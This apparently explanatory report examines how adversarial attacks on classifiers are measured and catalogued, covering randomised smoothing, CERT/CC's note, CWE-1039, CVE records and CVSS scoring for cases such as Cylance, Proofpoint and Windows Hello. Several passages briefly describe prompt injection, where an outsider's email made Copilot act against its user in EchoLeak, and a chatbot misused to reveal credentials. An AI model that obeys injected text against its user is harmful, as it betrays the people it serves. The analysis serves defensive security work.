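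A product can't measure pA exactly, so it estimates a lower limit from a sample, just as 3,000 clean trials gave an upper limit on the random error rate. Even if all n noisy copies receive the same label, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n). A hundred unanimous copies support a radius of about 1.5 × s, and 100,000 support about 3.8 × s. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds for each large photograph. They then counted the photographs that the product classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least a given size.

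| Guaranteed radius | Correct with the guarantee | Correct with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The photographs came from ImageNet, where random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. More noise allows a larger radius but makes the photographs harder to recognise, so accuracy falls even without an attack.

With a radius of 1, an attacker can change one colour value by the full range, or 1,000 values by about eight brightness steps each. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of 1.16 spread evenly over all of them alters each by less than one step. Changing every value by eight steps, the usual limit for small pictures, would require a radius of about 12.

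The guarantee does not cover larger changes. A sticker on a road sign can easily exceed the radius, and an infrared video of a laptop's owner is a new input rather than a small change to one that the laptop correctly rejects. The method also depends on this measure of size. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that researchers have used other kinds of noise to cover differently shaped sets of changes, but also that several studies have found limits to what smoothing can do. Malware detectors need a different kind of guarantee, such as one based on the vote among pieces of a file described in the section on Cylance.

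The guarantee covers only whether an answer will stay the same, not whether it is right, so a wrong answer can be guaranteed too. There is also a small chance, 0.1% in these experiments, that the sampling produces a false guarantee. The product gives no answer when the vote is close, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can make votes close on purpose. That is enough to get in if the product treats a missing answer as approval.

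### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples, which the article describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article does not set a required success rate or prescribe an adaptive test.

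The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Even then, Article 15 will probably not cover most of the products described here. The Act's list of high-risk biometric systems excludes those that only confirm a person's claimed identity, as Windows Hello does, and cars remain under separate approval rules.

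## How vulnerability catalogues record the weakness: CWE-1039, CVE and the CERT/CC note

In March 2020 CERT/CC published vulnerability note VU#425163 about neural networks in general. Its notes usually concern particular products, as the one on Cylance did, but this one names no vendor, and CERT/CC notified none. CERT/CC calls misclassification "a vulnerability in the algorithm", meaning gradient descent, the usual method of training a neural network. It concludes that an attacker who can interact with a network trained and used in the standard way can always make it misclassify. The attacks CERT/CC knew of took from seconds to weeks to compute on ordinary machines.

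If that is right, almost every product built on a neural network shares one vulnerability, and no vendor can patch it alone. Such a flaw fits poorly into the CVE list, which mostly numbers vulnerabilities in particular products, and better into CWE's list of flaw types. The errors in Cylance, Proofpoint and Windows Hello appear in different parts of these lists or in neither.

### What CERT/CC claims

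CERT/CC starts from ordinary training, the search for the parameters θ that give the smallest average loss. Finding the exact minimum is usually impractical, so developers settle for a good approximation, θ̂. Gradient descent gets there by changing the parameters a little at a time in the direction that reduces the loss. CERT/CC claims that an attacker can then take an input x that the network labels y and find another input x′ such that

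|x − x′| < ε and f(θ̂, x′) = y′,

where f(θ̂, x′) is the trained network's answer for x′, y′ is a different label of the attacker's choice and ε is "some arbitrary" limit on the size of the change.

This is too strong if "arbitrary" means as small as the attacker likes. The picture in the first section had a score of 0.9, and changing each of its 3,072 values by e could shift the score by at most 30.72 × e. To bring the score below zero, e has to exceed

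0.9 / 30.72 ≈ 0.029,

or about seven and a half brightness steps. An attacker limited to seven steps fails. Any classifier whose score varies continuously has a safe distance of this kind around every input that isn't exactly on the boundary. CERT/CC can fairly claim that the distance is often tiny, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits, but that is a finding about the networks people have tested and doesn't follow from the definition.

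Attackers can also fool models that were not trained by gradient descent. Nobody trained the invented malware scorer in the first section, and a padded file still got past it. The simple averaging method that Schmidt and colleagues analysed is also easy to attack if it has too few examples. CERT/CC acknowledges that other kinds of model exist and limits its note to models trained by gradient descent. A reader could still conclude that a different training method would solve the problem, which these examples do not support.

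Some networks trained by gradient descent have a guarantee against small changes to their input, such as those using randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues published a year before the note. CERT/CC's wording allows for this exception because it refers to the "currently-standard usage" of the algorithm, and randomised smoothing is too slow to be standard.

A bigger problem is that the formal statement covers only small changes, which leaves out the attacks on Cylance and Windows Hello. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) raises the same objection to much of the research on adversarial examples. Limiting the size of a change makes the mathematics tractable, but someone who can write to a file can usually change as much of it as they like. Three of the paper's four authors had also written the CERT/CC note.

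### Numbering an algorithm, a model or a product

Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if the flaw in CERT/CC's note received a CVE number. This matters because many organisations decide what to patch using scanning tools that look up installed software and report the CVE numbers that apply to it. When US government rules require agencies to patch "known" vulnerabilities, people usually take that to mean those in NIST's database, which accepts only flaws with a CVE number.

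CVE-2004-2761 is a precedent for giving an algorithm a CVE number. It covers a weakness in MD5, which computes short fingerprints of files. Under version 3.0 of the CVE Program's rules, which applied in 2020, a flaw in a shared specification got one number if there was no secure way to use the specification. Otherwise, each insecure product got its own number. Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a network by gradient descent, so they read the rules as calling for a single number.

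Under the rules, a flaw also counted as a vulnerability if it violated a product's security policy. Spring and colleagues suggested that a classifier's acceptable error rate could serve as that policy, which an attacker would violate by supplying otherwise rare inputs. A single error would then prove little, since a vendor that promises to miss at most 2% of malware can miss one file and still keep its promise. Three misses among ten randomly chosen malware files would be much stronger evidence, because at a 2% miss rate the chance of three or more is below one in a thousand. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) likewise treats the need for statistical validity as a basic difference between machine learning flaws and ordinary software bugs. But an attacker's files aren't a random sample, so a vendor could reply that its promise didn't cover them.

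CERT/CC left the severity fields of its note blank. Spring and colleagues filled them in and got a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. They assumed a remote attacker with no account and, as the worst outcome, a car crash. CVSS scores are based on the reasonable worst case, and an algorithm has so many uses that at least one will always have a terrible worst case. The researchers doubted that the result was reasonable and suspected that CVSS was unsuited to the task.

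They then considered assigning vulnerability numbers to individual trained models. Their example was a printed T-shirt that hid its wearer from two publicly available object detectors. The next table also includes the usual practice of assigning a number to a product.

| What gets the number | What a patch would be | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The algorithm | A new training method, then new versions of every affected network | Nobody owns gradient descent or knows the fix |
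| A trained model | A retrained model | An informed attacker can find new errors in it |
| A product | An update to any part of the product | The update may stop only the reported attack |

A standards body is responsible for MD5, but no one owns the basic method of training neural networks by gradient descent, which dates from the late 1980s. Vendors also rarely reveal which algorithms they use, so a scanning tool could not identify the affected products. Customers might learn only that they have a serious vulnerability and can do nothing about it.

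Assigning a CVE number to a particular model allows more specific advice. For the T-shirt, Spring and colleagues suggest enforcing a dress code or switching to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is harder to make than a printed one. The Windows Hello attack used a different kind of infrared light, but it suggests that infrared cameras may not be a reliable defence for long.

Spring and colleagues expected such a policy to add at most several hundred numbers a year to the roughly 20,000 the CVE Program was then assigning. Most of the new entries would probably score above 9, and every released model would have at least one open entry, because every known defence failed against an attacker who knew about it. Some researchers might stop publishing their models to avoid the stigma.

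Of the three, products are the easiest to assign a CVE number. Apple fixed one flaw in Face ID, CVE-2019-8760, by "improving Face ID machine learning models", and its customers only had to install an update. A number assigned to a product also covers fixes made outside the model. For example, Microsoft's patch for Windows Hello added a requirement that the colour camera detect a face. If the number had been assigned to the infrared model alone, that change would have counted only as a mitigation, because it may have left the model unchanged.

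Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation. Several of them, and several CERT/CC analysts, thought the algorithm's flaw belonged in CWE, as a type of weakness, rather than in CVE. They pointed out that it has no owner and that attackers can't reach every trained model. Many organisations must also fix vulnerabilities with CVE numbers quickly, but the only known remedy for this flaw was to surround the model with other protections.

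### How MITRE defines the weakness

CWE already had an entry for this weakness, CWE-1039, which MITRE added in March 2018 and revised heavily in April 2025. The left column of the table comes from a February 2024 copy of the entry. That copy's revision history lists no earlier change to the description, so this is probably the original wording.

| | Before April 2025 | Added in April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
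| Stated cause | Too little training data | Inadequate test and evaluation |
| Technologies named | Speech and image recognition | Automated cyber defence, chatbots and generative AI |
| Examples | Altered road signs and markings | Prompts that "jailbreak" a chatbot |
| Consequences | Wrong security decisions | Disrupted service, leaked data |
| Mitigations | None | Seven groups of methods |

The new reference to testing is useful because Microsoft had apparently left an infrared screen out of its tests as well as its training data. MITRE was slow to name cyber defence, doing so nearly six years after the Cylance bypass, although it had never presented its list of technologies as complete.

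Including chatbots makes the CWE-1039 entry less precise. MITRE defines the weakness as a failure to handle inputs that cause the product "to detect a different, incorrect concept". A filter that mistakes a hostile email for a harmless one fits this definition. But an assistant that follows instructions in the email may have interpreted the text correctly, and its error is to treat a stranger's text as a command. MITRE also describes jailbreaks as "better known as prompt injection attacks", though the two usually differ in who is attacking. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get around the chatbot's rules, whereas in EchoLeak an outsider's email made Copilot act against its user's interests.

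CWE arranges its entries in a hierarchy, with a few very general ones called pillars at the top. CWE-1039 sits directly below two of them, Protection Mechanism Failure (CWE-693) and Incorrect Comparison (CWE-697). The first suits malware scanners and face login, but not a car's sign recognition, which is there to help with driving rather than to stop an intruder. The second is harder to justify. When the invented scorer lets a padded file through, its comparison is correct, because 3 is less than 4, but the way it calculated the 3 is faulty. MITRE wonders whether the entry belongs elsewhere, perhaps beside the one for incorrect type conversion (CWE-704).

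CWE-1039 has no subtypes. Until April 2025, MITRE advised users to look for a better match among its subtypes, although it listed none. MITRE now says that this part of the hierarchy lacks detail, possibly because software security researchers have paid too little attention to classifying weaknesses. It allows the entry to be used for real vulnerabilities, but only after careful analysis of the cause.

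The missing subtypes matter because different causes need different repairs. Cylance's model gave too much weight to harmless text, Proofpoint revealed its scores, and Microsoft seems to have had no examples of a replayed infrared face. A developer told only that a product has CWE-1039 doesn't know which of these problems to look for. Spring and colleagues compared CWE in 2020 with a list of eleven deliberate attacks on machine learning, compiled by a group led by Microsoft and Harvard. CWE-1039 matched only one, which suggested that CWE needed at least ten more entries.

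According to Cisco, a CWE working group on AI collects suggestions and decides which are in scope. In July 2024 MITRE marked CWE-1039 as related to AI and added CWE-1426, on failing to check what an AI produces. In April 2026 it put CWE-1039 into a new category, CWE-1446, for weaknesses specific to AI and machine learning. The category only groups entries, and MITRE forbids using it to label a vulnerability. In its notes on the category, MITRE concedes that it is still hard to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses behind them.

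### What the individual records contain

The organisation that files a vulnerability normally chooses its weakness label, and NIST sometimes adds one, so the flaws below have five different labels between them.

| Flaw | Record | Weakness label | CVSS score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Windows Hello, infrared video | CVE-2025-26644 | CWE-1039 | 5.1 |
| AiDex chatbot | CVE-2025-3578 | CWE-1039 | 9.3 |
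| Cisco products using Snort | CVE-2023-20071 | CWE-1039 | 5.8 |
| Copilot, EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | CWE-77, later CWE-74 | 9.3 or 7.5 |
| Proofpoint email filter | CVE-2019-20634 | CWE-697 | 3.7 |
| Cylance antivirus | VU#489481, no CVE | – | – |
| Windows Hello, printed photograph | SYSS-2017-027, no CVE at publication | CWE-290 | – |

Most of these scores use version 3.1 of CVSS. When the damage stays within the vulnerable component, the formula is

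score = 6.42 × impact + 8.22 × access × complexity × privileges × interaction,

rounded up to one decimal place. The impact is 1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A), where C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Each is 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if none. For Windows Hello, Microsoft chose a high loss of integrity, local access (0.55), high complexity (0.44), no privileges (0.85) and no action by the victim (0.85):

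6.42 × 0.56 + 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 5.03,

which rounds up to 5.1.

The CVSS formula doesn't measure how often an attack works. Its closest input is attack complexity, which has only two values. If Microsoft had rated the complexity low (0.77), the score would have been 6.2. The captured infrared video and the less reliable generated video could receive the same score. CVSS therefore gives a customer little help in comparing a classifier that attackers can fool every time with one they can fool only occasionally.

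The AiDex record is inconsistent about whether an attacker needs an account. AiDex is a product with a chatbot, and before version 1.7 an attacker could misuse the chatbot to list other people's credentials and to create or change user accounts. The record's text describes the attacker as "authenticated", but its CVSS 4.0 score is for an attacker who needs no privileges. If the score reflected the need for an ordinary account, it would be 8.7 at most, which is "high" rather than "critical".

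CWE-1039 may also not be the best label for AiDex. The chatbot could apparently manage accounts on behalf of people who had no right to do so, which is an access control failure similar to the one in EchoLeak. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, published the AiDex record on 15 April 2025, twelve days after MITRE added chatbots to the CWE-1039 entry. Two months later, Microsoft filed EchoLeak under command injection, so the same kind of attack appears under two unrelated labels.

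Cisco's record has even less to do with learned classifiers. Snort inspects network traffic for attacks, but specially made traffic using FTP, a file transfer protocol, could avoid inspection and deliver a malicious file. The result resembles a classifier's miss, but Cisco attributes it to a flaw in Snort's FTP module and does not mention machine learning. The label may be defensible because CWE-1039 covers any automated mechanism that recognises complex inputs, but the record has no lessons for developers about machine learning.

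The formula gives Proofpoint's score of 3.7 to a difficult remote attack that causes a low loss of confidentiality and no other damage. That score makes sense if the harm is that outsiders learned how the filter works. But the researchers wanted that knowledge to get malicious emails delivered, and a filter that wrongly passes an email has arguably lost some integrity. Counting a low loss of integrity as well would raise the score to 4.8, from "low" to "medium". NIST labelled the flaw Incorrect Comparison, one of the two parents of CWE-1039, even though CWE-1039 is more specific and had existed for two years when the record appeared.

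*Microsoft Windows Hello Face Authentication* (Deeg and Buchegger, 2017) classified the printed-photograph attack as CWE-290, authentication bypass by spoofing, three months before MITRE added CWE-1039. That label describes what the attacker does, while Microsoft's label for the similar attack in 2025 describes what is wrong with the software. Both are reasonable, and Microsoft still called its flaw a "spoofing vulnerability" in the title, but someone who searches for one label won't find the other case. The 2021 bypass with a USB device did get a CVE number, CVE-2021-34466, in Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021).

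### Why the counts disagree

There are at least three different published counts of the vulnerabilities labelled CWE-1039. GCVE's page on MITRE's entry lists six: the CVE records for Windows Hello, AiDex and Snort, plus a copy of each from GitHub, a software-sharing site that keeps its own list of security advisories. CVElogic's page on the entry lists three because it counts only the CVE records. The vuln.today page, from May 2026, lists two because it leaves out Snort.

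That last page also gives an average severity of 7.2, the mean of 5.1 and 9.3. The average is meaningless because the two scores come from different versions of CVSS and rate flaws in a face login and a chatbot. The page lists AiDex as having no patch, but according to INCIBE's record, version 1.7 fixed the flaw.

No newer records seem to have appeared. A late July 2026 copy of MITRE's entry still lists three, the latest from April 2025. Having only three records in more than eight years mostly shows how seldom people use CWE-1039, rather than how rare the weakness is. Only one of the three, Windows Hello, clearly describes a learned classifier that an attacker fooled. The table of records contains four other cases in which someone got past a classifier or a biometric check, and none of them is labelled CWE-1039.

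Researchers who want a better estimate have to read the descriptions instead of relying on labels. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to classify CVE records from 2021 to 2025 as flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, or attacks on the AI itself. This method can find mislabelled cases, such as Proofpoint's, but not cases without a CVE record, such as Cylance's.

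### Lists of attacks and lists of flaws

Several other catalogues cover the same events from the attacker's side. MITRE's ATLAS describes attackers' goals and methods. NIST's 2025 taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. OWASP, a non-profit organisation best known for its list of the main security risks in web applications, also lists ten risks for machine learning, most of them named after attacks. The table shows where the attack on Proofpoint's filter fits in each.

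| Catalogue | What it lists | Place of the Proofpoint attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ATLAS | Attackers' goals and methods | A case study of copying a model and evading the original |
| NIST's taxonomy | Types of attack | Model extraction, then evasion |
| OWASP's machine-learning list | Mostly types of attack | Model theft and input manipulation |
| CWE | Types of flaw | Incorrect Comparison |
| CVE | Flaws in particular products | Email Protection up to 8 September 2019 |

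The lists of attacks describe this case better than the lists of flaws do. A reader of ATLAS can learn enough about the researchers' method to plan a test of a similar filter, while a developer learns almost nothing from the flaw label "Incorrect Comparison". But an attack can succeed for several reasons, and a list of attacks doesn't show which one applies to a given product. Input manipulation worked against both Cylance and Windows Hello, for example, but the repairs had nothing in common.

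CWE-1039 is supposed to describe a flaw, but its definition depends on an attack. A product has the weakness if it fails to handle inputs that someone has modified or constructed to fool it. This definition correctly describes the failure but not what to change. MITRE has difficulty separating attacks from weaknesses partly because researchers can often show that an input fools a model long before they can say why.

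### Whether every misclassification is a vulnerability

Not every classification mistake is a vulnerability, although MITRE states that any such mistake "can introduce a vulnerability". Suppose a scanner misses 2% of malware and scans 10,000 new malicious files a day. It misses 200 files a day, or 73,000 a year, which is more than three times the number of CVE numbers assigned to all software in 2019. A separate record for each missed file would be useless, and the scanner will detect many of them after the vendor's next update.

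NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that even a reliable method of fooling a model is rarely a vulnerability in the model, because a fooled model is still doing what its training made it do. NVIDIA compares this to an attacker who gets a website to pass harmful commands to its database. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the website, which should have checked the input. NVIDIA would give a model its own CVE number only if the model has failed in its intended function in a way that breaks a security guarantee and the number would help users identify and repair that model. It expects almost no case to qualify, except perhaps a model deliberately sabotaged during training.

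NVIDIA's second condition is a good one, even though the company sells AI hardware and software and so has an interest in keeping models off lists of vulnerabilities. Customers can use the CVE number for Windows Hello to find out which versions of Windows to update, but assigning one to gradient descent would only repeat that neural networks are open to a known kind of attack.

The comparison with a database is weaker. A website can check whether its input contains database commands because those commands follow fixed rules, but no such rules separate a picture of a real face from a picture of a replayed one. The classifier is often the part of the product that is supposed to check the input. The product is also still at fault under NVIDIA's argument, because NVIDIA blames the application that fails to detect hostile inputs, and an antivirus program that lets malware through because of some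 added text is such an application.

The case for recording these flaws is strongest when customers have to act. Cylance's customers had to install a patch, but the flaw had no CVE number, so a tool that searches by number would not have found it. A CVE record also lists the affected products and versions, so whoever wrote one would have had to state whether the home edition was still vulnerable, as Skylight claimed.

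Microsoft (2023) takes a position in between, accepting an altered input as a vulnerability only if the change "consistently leads to incorrect outputs" and has a demonstrable effect on security. The table applies these two conditions to a scanner's ordinary mistake and to three attacks from earlier sections.

| Finding | Consistent | Effect on security |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One malicious file that a scanner happens to miss | no | yes |
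| Text added to malware, against Cylance | yes, 340 of 384 files | yes |
| Infrared video, against Windows Hello | yes, all 1,320 attempts | yes |
| Two sticker designs that hid a stop sign from one car | yes, all three runs of each | not shown |

These results seem about right, but the rule covers only changes to a valid input. The infrared video was a recording, not an altered version of a valid input, so the rule, taken literally, would exclude a flaw that Microsoft later filed under CWE-1039. MITRE's wording is better here because it includes constructed inputs.

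"Consistently" is also the wrong test when attempts are easy to repeat. An attacker who can try 100 variants will probably succeed even if each has only a 2% chance of working, as the first section showed. A better test would be how likely an attacker is to succeed within the number of attempts the product allows. A face login that switches to a PIN after a few failures could then tolerate a higher success rate per attempt than a scanner that attackers can test on their own computers.

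A classifier's effect on security can change even when the classifier stays the same. Spring and colleagues cite their co-author Allen Householder's argument that buildings weren't vulnerable to aircraft until someone invented the aeroplane. Likewise, stickers on a stop sign posed no machine-learning security problem until cars began using classifiers to recognise signs. A sign-reading error that isn't worth recording today may become a vulnerability if the carmaker uses the same classifier in a driverless car.

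### The CVE Program's position in 2026

The rules that Spring and colleagues analysed left the decision largely to the organisations that assign CVE numbers, many of which are vendors dealing with their own products. If a vendor considered something a vulnerability in its product, the CVE Program had to treat it as one. Version 4.0 replaced those rules in August 2024. Microsoft and Cisco assigned the numbers for their own products, Windows Hello and Snort, while INCIBE assigned the one for AiDex and MITRE assigned Proofpoint's. Inconsistent records are to be expected when so many organisations make the decision.

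A CVE working group on AI has been trying to clarify when AI flaws should get a CVE number. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* from before the CVE Program's 2025 conference mention a document in preparation on this question, and later minutes describe a draft playbook that concentrates on prompt injection and on flaws in how software loads model files. The working group held that most problems arise in the applications that use AI models, not in the models themselves, which is close to NVIDIA's view. The board also discussed the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

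*No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security vendor Zafran, reports an early conclusion by the group that getting past a detector generally doesn't merit a CVE number. If this applies to malware scanners as well as prompt filters, Cylance's flaw wouldn't qualify for one. That would be hard to reconcile with CERT/CC's treatment of the flaw as a vulnerability, or with Microsoft's decision to number the Windows Hello bypass, in which the infrared video got past a liveness check. The article is a secondhand report of an early opinion, so it is weak evidence of what the final guidance will contain.

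The CVE Program's more recent work on AI mostly concerns the flood of reports from AI systems that search for bugs in ordinary software, rather than classifier errors. In July 2026 it held an online forum on these reports, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to the notes from the CVE Program (2026), participants complained of duplicates and false reports, and reached no clear consensus on wider changes to the programme.

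The CVE Program has also drawn up a six-month pilot in which leading AI companies could assign CVE numbers to flaws they find in other organisations' software. The *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence, validation by a person and a complete weakness label, and forbids assigning a number where a flaw "lacks meaningful real-world security relevance". These conditions resemble Microsoft's from 2023 and would suit classifier errors well, but the pilot doesn't mention misclassification. A company that finds a reliable way past an AI malware scanner would still have to decide for itself whether that is a vulnerability, and could describe the cause only with CWE-1039 or one of its very general parent entries.
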